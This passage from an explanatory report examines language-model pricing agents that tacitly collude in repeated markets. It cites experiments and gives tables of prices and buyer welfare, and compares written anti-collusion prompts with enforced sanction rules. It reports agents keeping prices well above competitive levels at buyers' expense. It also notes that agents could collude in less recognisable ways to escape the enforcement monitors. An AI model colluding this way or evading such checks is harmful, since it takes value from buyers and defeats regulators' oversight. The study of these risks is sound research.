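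The study's demand formula shows why such a price can last. At $1.80, each seller earns 0.327 per round. The best way to undercut is to charge about $1.61, which earns 0.364 for one round. If the other seller then returns to the competitive price forever, both earn 0.222. By the same reasoning as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, undercutting does not pay when

δ ≥ (0.364 − 0.327) / (0.364 − 0.222) ≈ 0.26.

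If the other seller notices undercutting only with probability ρ in each round, the condition becomes

δ ≥ 0.037 / (0.037 + 0.105ρ),

which is 0.78 when ρ is 10%. High prices are therefore harder to sustain when sellers are impatient or can't see what their rivals charge. The agents often wrote about avoiding price wars, but the experiment does not establish whether they reasoned in this way.

### Whose payoffs count

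So far, welfare has meant the sum of the agents' payoffs. If the agents are sellers, this measure leaves out the buyers. Suppose two sellers serve 100 buyers, each of whom will pay up to $2 for one unit that costs $1 to supply. If both sellers charge p, between $1 and $2, their joint profit is 100(p − 1) dollars, and the buyers' gain is 100(2 − p) dollars. The total is always $100, so any increase in the sellers' profit comes from the buyers. The sellers' welfare is highest at a price of $2, which leaves the buyers with no gain.

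When higher prices drive some buyers away, part of the total disappears as well. These figures follow from the demand formula in Keppo and colleagues' experiment:

| Price charged by both | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00, the cost | 0.000 | 1.176 | 1.176 |
| $1.47, competitive | 0.443 | 0.718 | 1.161 |
| $1.80, the agents' average | 0.653 | 0.424 | 1.077 |
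| $1.925, best for the sellers | 0.675 | 0.327 | 1.002 |
| $2.31 | 0.480 | 0.114 | 0.594 |

When the sellers raise the price from $1.47 to $1.80, they gain 0.210 and the buyers lose 0.294. Raising it above $1.925 hurts both sides, so the sellers' best price is no longer the worst possible one for buyers. Even so, at the sellers' best price, buyers lose more than half of what they would gain at the competitive price.

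A social weight does not solve this problem and can make it worse. If two sellers have λ = 1 and their welfare formula includes only sellers, they will aim for $1.925. If the formula also includes the buyers, the best price with the same λ is $1.00.

The Cournot game that Yao and colleagues studied is another example. As the two agents came to value each other's profit as much as their own, they cut output, which raised the profit margin buyers paid on each unit from 5 to 7.5.

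A designer therefore has to decide whose welfare counts before choosing a method. At the search service, for example, counting only the five agents' welfare leaves out anyone who relies on the service but has no agent in the group.

### What lowers the price

Keppo and colleagues changed one feature of the market at a time and ran each variation ten times. The table's last column gives the competitive price for the number of sellers in each market, calculated from the study's demand formula.

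| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | $1.47 |
| One patient agent, one that counts only current profit | $1.62 | $1.47 |
| One that sees its rival's prices, one that does not | $1.58 | $1.47 |
| One agent, one fixed Q-learning program | $1.51 | $1.47 |
| One agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | $1.47 |
| One 32-billion and one 14-billion-parameter agent | $1.78 | $1.47 |
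| Three patient agents | $2.00 | $1.37 |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | $1.33 |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | $1.31 |

Differences between agents in patience, information and type of algorithm all lowered prices. A difference in model size did not, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's prices.

The evidence that adding sellers brings prices closer to competitive levels is weaker than Keppo and colleagues suggest. They compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47, which puts five sellers only 3% above competition. But the competitive price for five sellers is $1.31, and they charged 15% more than that. Four sellers charged 23% more than their competitive price, about the same markup as two sellers. Three charged exactly the price that maximises their joint profit. The five-seller figure is also the lowest price any of the five charged in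 the final round, so the other four charged at least as much.

Results also varied with the model. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged an average of $2.31 over five runs, so high that the sellers would have earned more at $1.80. The price fell to $2.00 when the agents differed in patience and to $2.09 when they differed in information. Both prices are still above the one that is best for the sellers, so differences between agents do not always protect buyers.

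How owners deploy a model can matter even more. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which the cheaper seller gets all the customers and the total gain is fixed, as in the example with 100 buyers. Buyers kept 15% of the gain when both agents saw the full history, including each other's prices, and set a new price every round. They kept 95% when both agents saw only a summary of their own results and revised their pricing plans every 25 or 50 rounds.

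To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues varied the settings separately in a market with less similar products. Prices stayed high when the agents chose probabilities for several prices instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history roughly halved the excess over the competitive price. Agents with full histories and visible prices mentioned their rival's behaviour in at least 96% of their notes, compared with 3% to 6% for agents with summaries and hidden prices. The information that helps agents predict one another, and so cooperate in a social dilemma, also helps sellers keep prices high.

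Hiding prices from one seller does not always keep prices competitive. In one run, an agent with full information competed with an agent that saw only a summary of its own results. The first kept returning to a high price, and the second learned from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much. Prices stayed well above the competitive level, and the agent with less information earned 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds. In another run, that agent could see its rival's prices. It undercut the rival, which stayed at the maximum price, and the market price was even higher. Each result comes from a single run.

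### Written prohibitions and enforced rules

In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, telling two patient GPT-5-mini agents not to collude cut their average price from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. But this eliminates nearly all the sellers' profit, so the agents' owners have little reason to include such an instruction, and outsiders can't easily check whether they have.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, compared a written prohibition with enforced rules. Two selling agents repeatedly chose how much of several products to supply. In such Cournot markets, agents can collude without exchanging messages by each specialising in different products, so that they hardly compete. The researchers tested six combinations of models under three conditions:

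- With no rules, the agents simply pursued profit.
- With a written prohibition, their prompts included a fixed set of principles against collusion.
- With enforced rules, a public document listed the possible legal states of a firm, the sanctions for collusion and the ways to regain good standing. One program looked for evidence of collusion in the market results, and another applied the listed sanctions and recorded them in a permanent log.

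The enforcement programs altered only the consequences of the agents' choices. The researchers ran each condition 90 times and graded each run by how far the firms had divided up the market. Severe collusion occurred in 45 runs (50%) without rules and in five (5.6%) with enforced rules. The average grade fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written prohibition brought no reliable improvement.

This result conflicts with the one for GPT-5-mini, but the models, games and instructions all differed, so it is unclear which difference was responsible. Still, the result suggests that a regulator shouldn't rely on a written prohibition. The enforced rules could also fail, because both the sanctions and the grades depend on patterns in the market results. Agents that learned to collude in a less recognisable way could avoid the sanctions and still receive a good grade.

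The enforcer also has to be independent of the sellers. The contracts in the previous section required every signer's consent, and sellers have no reason to consent to rules that lower their joint profit. They would benefit from a contract that penalizes price cuts. At $1.80, undercutting earns a seller an extra 0.037 for one round, so a fine slightly above that, paid to the other seller, would keep even a completely impatient agent from lowering its price.
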